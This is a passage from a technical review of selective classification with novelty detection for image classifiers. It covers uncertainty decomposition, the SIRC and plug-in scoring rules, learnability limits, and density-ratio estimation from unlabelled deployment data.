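Those tests contained only known classes. Heng and Soh report that their methods also did best on novel classes, but the theory gives less support for that result. Δ-KNN estimates what failures look like using only misclassified training images, which include no novel inputs.

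## Whether separating two kinds of uncertainty improves the rule

The best rule adds r(x), the classifier's chance of error on familiar inputs, to a weighted g(x), which measures novelty. Many researchers hope to estimate something like this pair by dividing a network's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more data can reduce it. A photograph too dark to show whether the animal is a lion or a tiger has high aleatoric uncertainty. A clear photograph of a white lion may have high epistemic uncertainty if the network trained only on tawny ones.

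### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

The usual way to separate the two kinds starts with several models, either separately trained networks or repeated runs of one network with dropout. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if two classes have half each. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models' predictions + mutual information

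The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy, usually called expected entropy, is the aleatoric estimate. The mutual information is the epistemic estimate. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities, and it grows as they disagree. Here are four photographs and two models that know only lions and tigers:

| Photograph | Chance of "lion", model 1 | Chance of "lion", model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
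|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Dark lion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First leopard | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Second leopard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

*JUCAL* (2026) compares cases like the dark lion to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis. The first leopard is more like two doctors who are each confident of a different diagnosis. The average prediction is 50% lion for both photographs, so their total entropy is the same, but mutual information is higher for the leopard. Mutual information doesn't help with the second leopard, because both models confidently classify it as a tiger.

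### The case for two estimates

The argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that detecting ambiguity and detecting novelty require different information, so a system that estimates both well should catch more failures.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* by adding ambiguous digits to a standard collection of handwritten ones and using pictures of clothing as novel inputs. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high. Feature density, a measure of how common an input's features were in training, separated digits from clothing but not clear digits from ambiguous ones.

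Their method uses both scores and needs only one run of one network. During training, spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between inputs. This constraint, together with connections that carry each layer's input past it unchanged, helps keep different inputs apart in the features. Without the constraint, a network may give novel inputs the same features as familiar ones, which the researchers call feature collapse. After training, the designer fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features. Low density under these Gaussians indicates novelty, and high entropy in the ordinary softmax output indicates ambiguity.

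For a network trained on CIFAR-10, feature density distinguished images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for softmax entropy. With CIFAR-100 images in place of house numbers, the AUROCs were 91.3% and 89.4%. The total entropy of a five-network ensemble reached 97.7% on house numbers and 92.1% on CIFAR-100. The ensemble's mutual information did slightly worse on both, at 97.2% and 91.3%, but slightly better on TinyImageNet. Separating the ensemble's uncertainty therefore made little difference even to detecting out-of-distribution inputs, where it should help most.

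The digits and clothing give a good reason to use two scores. A SCOD system should accept the clear digits and reject most of the rest, and neither softmax entropy nor feature density can do this alone. Using both helps because they fail on different inputs, but this doesn't mean that each must measure only one kind of uncertainty.

### How the two kinds relate to r and g

Errors on familiar inputs can come from either kind of uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) writes a classifier's risk at x as A(x) + E(x), where A is the risk of the best possible classifier and E, the regret, is the extra risk of the actual one. Suppose that 70% of photographs that look like x show a lion and 30% a tiger. The best classifier answers "lion" and is wrong 30% of the time, so A is 0.3. A network that answers "tiger" is wrong 70% of the time, so its E is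 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

They measured the two parts on a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about fifty people had labelled each image, using the spread of the labels to approximate the true class probabilities. Regret, the epistemic part, made up 69% of the risk for the median method under the logarithmic loss that networks train on. Across a group of data sets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, the median was 59% when the networks trained on one label per image. Much of the risk on familiar inputs is therefore epistemic, and an aleatoric estimate is not suited to detecting it.

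The density ratio g(x) measures neither kind of uncertainty. It depends on how common an input is in each group, not on its label or what the classifier has learned. In their 2025 critique of novelty scores, Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would disappear, but novel inputs would still exist. For example, a leopard would still be novel to a classifier trained on any number of lion and tiger photographs.

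They demonstrated this with a final layer that sorts images into airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation of the uncertainty in its weights. As they added training data, that uncertainty shrank, and novelty detection got worse until it was close to that of an ordinary network. Larger networks may have a similar problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work on "epistemic collapse", in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty vanishes as a network grows.

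The opposite mismatch can also occur. A model may have high epistemic uncertainty about a white lion even if white lions are far more common among in-distribution inputs than among novel ones.

Putting A + E in place of r in the optimal rule gives

reject x if A(x) + E(x) + μ · g(x) > λ

A and E have the same weight because a misclassification does the same harm whatever caused it. A designer who can estimate their sum gains nothing by splitting it, and softmax confidence already estimates the sum. Paplhám and colleagues prove that A and E can need different weights if the designer limits regret as well as risk. The best score for in-distribution inputs is then (1 − w) · A + w · E, with w between ½ and 1. The score ranks inputs by ordinary risk when w = ½ and by regret alone when w = 1.

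Conflating the two kinds of uncertainty can reduce coverage, because the system may reject ambiguous inputs that the classifier gets right. Xia and Bouganis suggest that it may do no harm, extending their point that a score for SCOD need not separate misclassified inputs from novel ones. But if a score gives a novel image, such as one of a leopard, the same value as a dark photograph with a 40% chance of error, no threshold can reject the leopard and keep the dark photograph. Li and colleagues found this kind of overlap in ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

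### Testing the split

If the two estimates work as intended, expected entropy should be better at catching errors on ordinary test images, and mutual information should be better on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two estimates in their benchmark, using Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives some of the AURCs for the small convolutional networks, where lower is better.

| Training set and test | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
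|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| Camera traps, ordinary images | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Camera traps, new species | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| CIFAR-10, novel images from CIFAR-100 | 0.223 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10, novel house numbers | 0.429 | 0.453 |
| CIFAR-100, novel house numbers | 0.544 | 0.535 |

Expected entropy did better than mutual information on five of the six ordinary test sets, as the theory predicts. But it also did better on eight of the eleven tests with new classes, while mutual information did better on only two. With the vision transformer, mutual information did not do better on any of the eleven. Many of the differences are small, and dropout is only one way of producing disagreement. Still, the tests with new classes leave out misclassified familiar images, which should have favored an epistemic measure like mutual information.

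One possible reason is that the two estimates are strongly correlated. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods, twelve of which produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45.

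They also tested how well each method told ordinary images from corrupted copies. The best of the ensemble-like methods was a shallow ensemble, whose members share most of their layers, but it did no better than a plain network when the researchers used its epistemic estimate instead of its best-performing score. Deep deterministic uncertainty came last, with an AUROC of 67.5%, although it had done well on new classes. The Mahalanobis distance came first, but the researchers had tuned it on the same corruptions at the same strength, and it no longer led when they made the corruptions stronger.

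This is an odd test of a rejection rule, since the plain network still classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly. The correlations are more informative. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the plain network's uncertainty, and they recommend pairing separate scores like these instead of splitting one.

Paplhám and colleagues dispute that a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates proves that the separation failed. In CIFAR-10 images with fifty labels each, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87, so accurate estimates would be correlated too. Ranking the images by total risk or by regret gave almost the same order, so such data can't be used to test whether separate estimates are useful.

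Risk and regret order the images quite differently in two data sets, one of pigs and one of trees. A method's shortfall is how far it falls below the best possible trade-off between coverage, risk and regret. The best weighted sum of a method's two estimates reduced this shortfall by only 4% and 9%, compared with the better estimate alone. The weights were chosen on the test images, which overstates the sum's benefit. The comparison included no novel inputs.

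Two other recent tests use data where the true uncertainty is known. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a criterion that each estimate should change with its own kind of uncertainty but not with the other, and reports that no current method fully meets it. In one pretrained model, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true *aleatoric* uncertainty, compared with 0.312 in a model trained from scratch.

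*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on tables of real measurements with artificial targets. The task was to predict a number, not a class. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible answers but missed the predictor's bias. The second leopard is a simple example of such an error, because models that make the same mistake don't disagree.

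Some results are more favourable. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that a deep ensemble's epistemic estimate clearly beat a single ImageNet network at detecting novel images far from the training data. The single network was highly competitive at rejecting errors on familiar images, a test that used total uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that mutual information was the most reliable of three epistemic measures at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. That comparison leaves out total entropy, so it can't show that removing the aleatoric part helped. Neither paper tests errors and novel inputs together, as SCOD does.

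### When the cause matters

An operator may need to know why an input is uncertain even if the reason doesn't affect whether to reject it. Wizgall and colleagues mention consulting experts, testing further and collecting new data as possible responses. An operator might send ambiguous scans to a doctor and set novel ones aside for labelling, so that the next version of the classifier can include their class. The operator can sort the inputs this way after the system has rejected them.

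The evidence for collecting labels where epistemic uncertainty is high is weak. The rationale is that labelling an inherently ambiguous image does little to improve the network. But when Hofman and colleagues compared ways of selecting examples to label, selecting by total uncertainty consistently beat selecting by epistemic uncertainty on tabular data, and did at least as well on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because ambiguity is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful.

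Paplhám and colleagues chose examples by their true regret, calculated from the repeated labels, and generally got worse results than with ordinary scores such as entropy. Poor estimates of regret are therefore not the whole explanation. On most of their data sets, true regret did about as well as random choice, or worse. The value of a label depends on how much it improves the network on all inputs, and a large error on one strange image may have little bearing on the others. An operator who wants to discover new classes needs a novelty score, and these experiments are not evidence against using one, because their candidates belonged to known classes.

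Sending ambiguous inputs to an expert makes sense only if the expert can find out more. Suppose a photograph is so dark that 55% of photographs like it show a lion and 45% a tiger. An expert who sees only the photograph will be wrong as often as a network that answers "lion". A doctor who can order another scan has a better chance of being right.

For cases where no more information is available, *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a predictor that rejects an input only if its expected regret is too high. It would accept the dark photograph, where the network has an error rate of 45% but zero regret. It would reject a photograph that the network labels a lion but that has a 95% chance of showing a tiger, provided it could detect the regret of 0.9. An operator who wants to avoid all wrong answers would still reject both photographs.

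## Blending softmax confidence with feature-norm and residual scores

The best rule uses both r(x), the chance of error, and the density ratio g(x). Softmax confidence provides an estimate of r(x), but an ordinary classifier has no output that corresponds to g(x). Several methods instead use a novelty score computed from the network's features, which requires no out-of-distribution examples or further training. They combine this score with confidence in different ways, and whether the result is better than confidence alone can depend on how they do it.

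### Two signals in the features

Xia and Bouganis blended softmax confidence with either the feature norm or the residual. The feature norm is the sum of the absolute values of the features. It may indicate a novel input because training strengthens features that respond to the patterns separating the classes. An image without those patterns may produce weak responses across all the features, and therefore a small norm.

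The residual measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main subspace, the set of directions in which the training images mostly vary. For ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 features per image, Xia and Bouganis used a main subspace of 1,000 dimensions. A large residual means the image produced a combination of features that was rare in training.

For example, suppose a network has three features and its training images hardly vary in the third.

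| Photograph | Features | Feature norm | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 3, 1, 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Leopard | 3, 1, 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Blank wall | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The residual flags only the leopard, and the feature norm flags only the wall. By feature norm, the leopard even looks more familiar than the lion. If the final layer uses only the first two features, the lion and the leopard get identical logits, so softmax confidence can't distinguish them.

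The scores are uneven on real networks too. On the ResNet-50, the feature norm separated correct predictions from iNaturalist wildlife photographs with an AUROC of 85.7%, but the residual's AUROC was 40.1%. A value below 50% means the residual tended to be smaller for the novel photographs than for the familiar ones. A good blend would use a feature score where it is informative and ignore it elsewhere, without knowing in advance which case applies.

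### Sums and products

Let S1 be the confidence score and S2 the novelty score, which is either the feature norm or the negated residual, so that a higher S2 means a more familiar input. Each input is a point on a plane, with S1 on the horizontal axis and S2 on the vertical axis. A threshold on confidence alone is a vertical line, and the system accepts everything to its right. Errors on familiar inputs lie further left than correct predictions but at about the same height. If S2 is useful, novel inputs lie lower.

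A sum, S1 + c·S2, tilts the line between accepted and rejected inputs. ViM is a sum of this kind, with the energy score as S1 and the residual as S2. The tilt helps to reject novel inputs, but it also affects the ranking of familiar inputs, where S2 carries almost no information about whether the prediction is right. Suppose each standard deviation of S2 above or below its mean adds or subtracts 0.07. A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.90 and an S2 one standard deviation below the mean scores 0.83. An error with a confidence of 0.80 and an S2 one standard deviation above the mean scores 0.87. The sum therefore ranks the error above the correct prediction, although confidence alone would rank them correctly. A smaller c would avoid this mistake but would also catch fewer novel inputs.

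Thresholding the product S1·S2 gives a curved boundary. GradNorm is derived from the network's gradients, but Xia and Bouganis point out that it essentially multiplies the feature norm by a softmax-based score. They found that a product separates errors from correct predictions poorly when S1 is high. Adding a constant to every S2 value can also change how the product ranks inputs. With S2 values of 20 and 40, inputs with confidences of 0.95 and 0.50 score 19 and 20, so the second ranks higher. Adding 100 to both S2 values changes the scores to 114 and 70, which reverses the order, although neither image has become more familiar relative to the other.

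On the ResNet-50, GradNorm did worse than softmax confidence at both tasks. Its AUROC was 60.2% for detecting misclassified inputs, compared with 90.4% for softmax confidence, and averaged 85.2% for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, compared with 91.0%.

### How SIRC bends the boundary

Xia and Bouganis designed a third combination, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), to leave the order of familiar inputs almost untouched. With softmax confidence as S1, the formula is

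C = −(1 − S1) · (1 + exp(−b(S2 − a)))

The system accepts inputs with a high C. The first factor is how far confidence falls below its maximum, and the second increases that gap when S2 is low. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of S2 and b to one divided by the standard deviation. Both values come from in-distribution data, so setting them requires no out-of-distribution examples.

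The next table applies the formula to inputs with a confidence of 0.95. The last column gives the confidence an input with an average S2 would need to get the same score.

| S2 | Multiplier | SIRC score | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 standard deviations below | 1.37 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| 3 below | 2.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 below | 3.72 | −0.19 | 0.82 |
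| 5 below | 8.39 | −0.42 | 0.60 |

Ordinary variation in S2 hardly changes the score, and the penalty grows quickly only when S2 is lower than for almost any familiar input. The sum ranked the error above the correct prediction, but the correct prediction now scores −0.11 and the error −0.20, so the correct one ranks higher again. On the plane, the boundary is nearly vertical at ordinary values of S2 and bends towards higher confidence at lower values, in the shape of a sigmoid.

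When S1 is exactly 1, the first factor is zero, so the score is zero, the highest possible value, however novel the input is. The sum above instead subtracts 0.35 for five standard deviations at any confidence, which takes one input from 0.95 to 0.60 and another from 1.00 to 0.65. SIRC lowers the first input's score but not the second's, so it would always accept a leopard that the network called a tiger with full confidence.

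Before rounding, softmax confidence is always below 1, and even a tiny gap can be enough for S2 to lower the score. An input with a confidence of 0.9999 and an S2 ten standard deviations below the mean scores −0.11, about the same as an average input with a confidence of 0.90. But if 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, SIRC can't lower the input's score unless the designer computes 1 − S1 more precisely.

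Narasimhan and colleagues object to the formula on theoretical grounds. The optimal rule adds the same penalty for a given density ratio at every level of confidence. SIRC's penalty is proportional to the shortfall in confidence, so the same drop in S2 raises the penalty eight times as much at a confidence of 0.60 as at 0.95. SIRC is therefore not optimal in general, even for the version of the problem that Xia and Bouganis posed. In practice, however, the proportional penalty protects confident, correct predictions when S2 is misleading.

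### What SIRC gained

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on three convolutional networks that classify 200 ImageNet classes, using nine collections of novel images. They also tried a version with negative softmax entropy as S1, replacing 1 − S1 in the formula with the entropy. Entropy combined with the residual did best. On ResNet-50, its AUROC for separating correct predictions from novel inputs averaged 93.4%, against 91.8% for entropy alone. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, adding the residual reduced the share of novel images accepted from 38.2% to 30.1% on ResNet-50 and from 34.5% to 28.0% on DenseNet-121.

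Adding the residual barely worsened the detection of misclassified inputs. The rule accepted about 54% of the ResNet-50's errors with or without the residual, and across the three networks, SIRC reduced the AUROC for errors by less than 0.2 points.

However, the average gain comes from only a few collections. The AUROC for random noise rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, which accounts for more than 60% of the total improvement. Without the noise images, the average gain is about 0.7 points. The AUROC for texture photographs rose from 93.8% to 96.7%, while those for near novel images and wildlife changed by less than 0.1 points. Combining entropy with the feature norm gave smaller but more even gains, raising the AUROC for eight of the nine collections by at most 1.3 points.

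SIRC's strongest advantage is that it loses little when the novelty score fails. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual's AUROC was only 38.1%. Adding the residual to the energy score, as ViM does, raised the share of these images accepted from 14.2% to 44.6%, while adding it to entropy through SIRC raised the share from 17.6% to 18.1%. Xia and Bouganis also varied the share of novel inputs and the relative weight of the two failures, and found that this version of SIRC beat softmax confidence except where in-distribution errors made up most of the risk.

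### A plug-in version of the best rule

Narasimhan and colleagues kept the additive form of the best rule and plugged in existing scores for its unknown parts. In this report's notation, their rule is

reject x if (1 − S1(x)) + μ/s(x) > λ

where s(x) is a novelty score that stands in for 1/g(x). They call the rule "black-box" because it accepts any pair of existing scores. The weight μ and threshold λ depend on the costs and on how many inputs the system may reject, and the researchers search for the best setting for each limit.

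They prove that the rule comes close to the best possible one if the estimates of the class probabilities and the density ratio are accurate. But a feature norm of 40 doesn't mean that an image is 40 times as common among in-distribution inputs as among novel ones. The proof therefore gives little assurance when s(x) is a feature score. (They also propose learning the ratio from unlabelled deployment data, which requires such data.)

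They used a pretrained ResNet-101 for their main test on ImageNet. The table gives the area under their joint risk curve (lower is better) for six of their eight collections of novel images, with the usual threefold weight on those images.

| Novel images | Softmax confidence | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
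| LSUN scenes | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist wildlife | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |

The plug-in rule with the residual did best on these first four collections and on photographs of faces. On the other three, including ImageNet-O, it did worse than softmax confidence. With the feature norm, the plug-in rule did worse than softmax confidence on all eight. SIRC with the residual made smaller gains but beat softmax confidence on seven of the eight, and on the eighth its area was only 0.002 higher.

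On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-56, the plug-in rule that used the feature norm beat both softmax confidence and SIRC on all five novel collections in the main test. The area fell from 0.318 to 0.223 for house numbers and from 0.350 to 0.241 for textures. With the residual, the plug-in rule did even better on house numbers (0.204) but much worse on textures (0.461). The combined score separated textures from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of only 43.2%, so the added term moved many texture scores in the wrong direction. SIRC with the same residual had an area of 0.355 on textures, almost the same as softmax confidence.

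Another test used a ResNet-50, 200 ImageNet classes and twelve datasets of novel inputs. The plug-in rule with the residual did worse than softmax confidence on five of the twelve, by up to 0.068, while SIRC with the residual did worse on one, by 0.002. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule often does worse than SIRC when the density ratio is poorly estimated. A designer who knows what kind of novel input to expect, and has checked the feature score on it, can gain more from the plug-in rule, but SIRC is safer otherwise.

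### A re-test on other networks

Li and colleagues also tested both methods in their 2026 paper on joint reliability assessment, using their CIFAR-100 network (ResNet-18) and their ImageNet network (DeiT-B). The table gives AURCs for a single threshold, with near or far novel images in the test set.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
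| Softmax confidence | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| SIRC, softmax confidence and residual | 0.199 | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 0.199 | 0.350 | 0.268 | 0.119 |
| Plug-in, residual | 0.199 | 0.357 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in, feature norm | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.244 | 0.102 |

On CIFAR-100, SIRC slightly beat softmax confidence, but with far novel images its best version (0.350) did worse than the energy score (0.346) or ReAct (0.336) alone. The plug-in rule with the feature norm matched softmax confidence to three decimal places. On ImageNet, neither method beat softmax confidence.

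These results look very different from the large gains that Narasimhan and colleagues reported on CIFAR-100, partly because of the measure. Li and colleagues count an accepted novel input the same as an accepted error, and giving novel inputs less weight reduces the gain from detecting them. Narasimhan and colleagues varied this weight. When accepting a novel input counted nine times as much as an error, the plug-in rule with the feature norm lowered the area from 0.385 to 0.237, averaged over the five collections. With equal weights, it lowered the area only from 0.275 to 0.249.

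That is still a clear gain, so the measure can't explain why Li and colleagues found none. The scaling of the novelty score is a more likely reason, though they don't report the scaling or the costs they used for the plug-in rule. Suppose familiar images have an average feature norm of 300 and a standard deviation of 30. The term 1/s(x) is then 0.0033 for an average image and 0.0067 for one that is five standard deviations below average. If μ is 1, the extreme image loses a third of a percentage point of confidence, which would hardly change the ranking. To match the penalty that SIRC applies at a confidence of 0.95, μ would have to be about 110. SIRC avoids this problem because a and b adjust to the mean and spread of the score.

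The classifiers differed too. Narasimhan and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 network on only half the training images, which may have weakened its softmax confidence and left more room for improvement.

On DeiT-B, most of the large losses seem to come from entropy rather than the feature scores. With entropy as S1, SIRC's AURC on near novel images was 0.264 with the feature norm and 0.268 with the residual. With softmax confidence as S1, it was 0.245 with either. Replacing entropy with softmax confidence therefore changed AURC much more than switching feature scores did. On the convolutional networks, by contrast, entropy was the better S1 for detecting novel inputs. The feature scores did not help DeiT-B even with softmax confidence as S1, but one transformer is too few to show that they fail on transformers generally. Scores related to the residual detected novel inputs well on the transformers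 that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested.

### When the features lose the signal

A feature score can detect only differences that remain in the features after training. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that many practical classifiers lose these differences because their training images all come from one visual domain. In a collection of tissue slides, for example, every class shares the same microscope and staining. These shared properties don't help separate the classes, so the usual training objective doesn't reward the network for representing them. The features may then fail to reflect that a satellite photograph lacks these properties.

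The researchers measured this loss with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the features vary. The 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2. On six of their eight data sets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, whose classes vary more internally.

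When the features vary in so few directions, both familiar and novel images have little left outside the main subspace, so their residuals are hard to tell apart. Still, in 38 of 40 tests of ordinarily trained networks, novel images had more of their features outside the class directions, on average, than familiar ones.

Fine-tuning can cause the same loss in a network that starts with rich features. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned general features from a broad mix of images. With those features, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance rejected only 1.1% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of images from other domains. After fine-tuning on the single-domain data sets, it rejected 22.3%. For unseen classes from the same domain, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 81.2% to 68.3%, which is still very high.

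Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This raised the effective rank in almost every test. ViM then had to reject 15.7% of familiar images to catch 95% of those from other domains, down from 26.4%. The improvement supports their explanation because only the features changed, not the scoring formula. To catch 95% of images from unseen classes in the same domain, ViM still had to reject 60.7% of familiar images.

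These experiments measured only novelty detection and did not include SIRC or the plug-in rule, but the consequences for both follow from their formulas. If novel images have ordinary values of S2, SIRC multiplies their shortfall in confidence by about 1.05, as it does for familiar images, and so falls back on softmax confidence. That fallback is weak in these networks, where catching 95% of images from other domains with softmax confidence meant rejecting 51.3% of familiar images. The plug-in rule has no such fallback, because it adds the novelty term at full weight even when the term is uninformative. Designers can check for this problem before deployment by computing the effective rank from training images alone. If it is close to the number of classes, the feature norm and the residual may add little.

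## Learning the rule with and without examples of novel inputs

SIRC and the plug-in rule use a feature score in place of the density ratio g(x), but no such score can work for every kind of novel input. Franc and colleagues proved in 2024 that no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal rule for SCOD from in-distribution data alone unless the designer assumes something about the distributions. Unlabelled inputs collected at deployment can supply some of the missing information.

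### Why in-distribution data are not enough

A problem is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some algorithm can almost certainly get as close to the best possible result as the designer wants, using a number of examples that doesn't depend on the distribution. The theorem is that SCOD is not PAC learnable from in-distribution data whenever the algorithm can choose among at least two different rejection rules.

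Suppose a classifier tells tigers from house cats without error, using only an animal's size. It receives 250 tigers, 250 house cats and 500 novel animals. Rejecting a tiger or a house cat adds 0.2 to the loss, and accepting a novel animal adds 1. If the novel animals are lions, which are about as big as tigers, the best rule rejects every large animal, for a total loss of 50. If they are foxes, which are about as big as house cats, the same rule rejects the tigers and accepts all 500 foxes, for a total loss of 550.

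The training data contain only tigers and house cats, so they are identical in both cases and we can't tell from them which rule is better. The safest choice is to reject everything, which gives a loss of 100 in either case, twice the minimum. More training data would not reduce this loss.

The formal proof builds on an earlier result about novelty detection with fixed costs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended that result from a 2022 paper. Franc and colleagues choose the costs and the novel share so that the cost-based rule has the same weight on g(x), αφ/(1 − α), and the same threshold as their own rule. An algorithm that could learn their rule could then also learn the cost-based rule, which the earlier result rules out.

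In the example, the problem is that a lion and a tiger give the same reading. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that novelty detection can remain impossible to learn even when novel and in-distribution inputs never overlap in this way. Infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample, and some of them have novel inputs in the gaps between sampled points. If a tenth of all inputs are novel, a system that accepts everything misjudges 10% of them, and no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 9%.

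### What the theorem leaves open

These results describe the worst case over all possible distributions, so they don't rule out methods that assume something about novelty. Garov and Chaudhuri work out which assumptions are enough. Their basic procedure accepts an input only if it could not be novel under any pair of distributions that fits the training data. If the designer knows that novel inputs always lie more than some fixed distance from in-distribution ones, the system can accept everything within that distance of a training example. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all in-distribution inputs.

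Near novel inputs are also learnable if they don't overlap with in-distribution ones and one of the two densities changes smoothly and no faster than a known rate. In both cases, the number of examples needed can depend on the distribution, unless the in-distribution inputs fit inside a region of known size. Knowing only that the in-distribution inputs fill a region without holes or dents isn't enough, because most of the inputs might lie along the region's edge, which a finite sample can't trace exactly.

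Franc and colleagues call it futile to look for an efficient algorithm that learns from in-distribution data alone and makes no assumptions. This is true if the algorithm must come with a guarantee for every distribution, but a feature score can still work well on the novel inputs a system receives. Using the residual, for instance, means assuming that novel inputs combine features in unusual ways, which was true of random noise but not of colonoscopy frames. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

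### Reading the density ratio from wild data

A designer can record the inputs a system receives after deployment instead of guessing what novel inputs look like. These inputs, called wild data, are a mixture of in-distribution and novel inputs, with no labels to show which are which. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives two reasons to prefer wild data to a collection of outliers assembled in advance: the collection may not match the novel inputs that arrive later, and removing known classes from it takes a lot of work.

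In the example of the tigers and house cats, wild data would show where the novel inputs are. If the novel animals were lions, 750 of the 1,000 recorded animals would be large, compared with half of the training animals, and this excess would show that the novel inputs are among the large animals.

The same comparison works at any input x. Let ρ be the share of wild inputs that are novel, which may differ from the share π at a later time. Let h(x) be the density of wild inputs at x divided by the density of training inputs at x. Since the wild data are a mixture,

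h(x) = (1 − ρ) + ρ · g(x)

and therefore

g(x) = (h(x) − (1 − ρ)) / ρ

A second classifier can estimate h(x) by learning to tell training inputs from wild ones. If it trains on equal numbers of both and outputs w(x), the probability that x is wild, then h(x) = w(x)/(1 − w(x)). The table shows what a perfect second classifier would output for inputs A and C from the section on the best rule and for an input that is certainly in-distribution.

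| Input | g | w, if half the wild data are novel | w, if a tenth are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.667 | 0.545 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.476 |
| Certainly in-distribution | 0 | 0.333 | 0.474 |

When few wild inputs are novel, the classifier's outputs lie close together, so small errors in them change the estimate of g more. If the output for C is too high by 0.01, the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.15 in the first case and to 0.47 in the second.

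A pure novelty detector could skip the correction for in-distribution inputs, because h(x) and g(x) rank inputs in the same order. The joint rule needs the correction because it adds the ratio to r(x), and using h(x) instead of g(x) would make the penalty for novelty only ρ times as large as it should be.

The correction requires a value for ρ, which the data determine only if no share of the novel inputs follows the same distribution as the training inputs. Suppose half the wild data are novel, but a fifth of those novel inputs do follow the training distribution. The wild data then look the same as a mixture with 40% novel inputs, so no method can distinguish the two cases. Using 40% instead of 50% would raise the weight on g(x) by a quarter. Franc and colleagues argue that real data usually meet the condition.

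The derivation also assumes that in-distribution inputs look the same in both samples. If a hospital has replaced its scanner, the second classifier can separate the samples by scanner. It would then assign high novelty to all the new scans, including those the first classifier diagnoses correctly.

### Two ways to build the estimate

Franc and colleagues call their method POSCOD, for "plugin estimate of the optimal SCOD strategy". It starts with an ordinary classifier, whose softmax confidence gives the estimate of r(x). The second classifier uses the features of the first, φ(x), and outputs the probability that x comes from the training data:

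1 / (1 + |a| + exp(θ · φ(x) + b))

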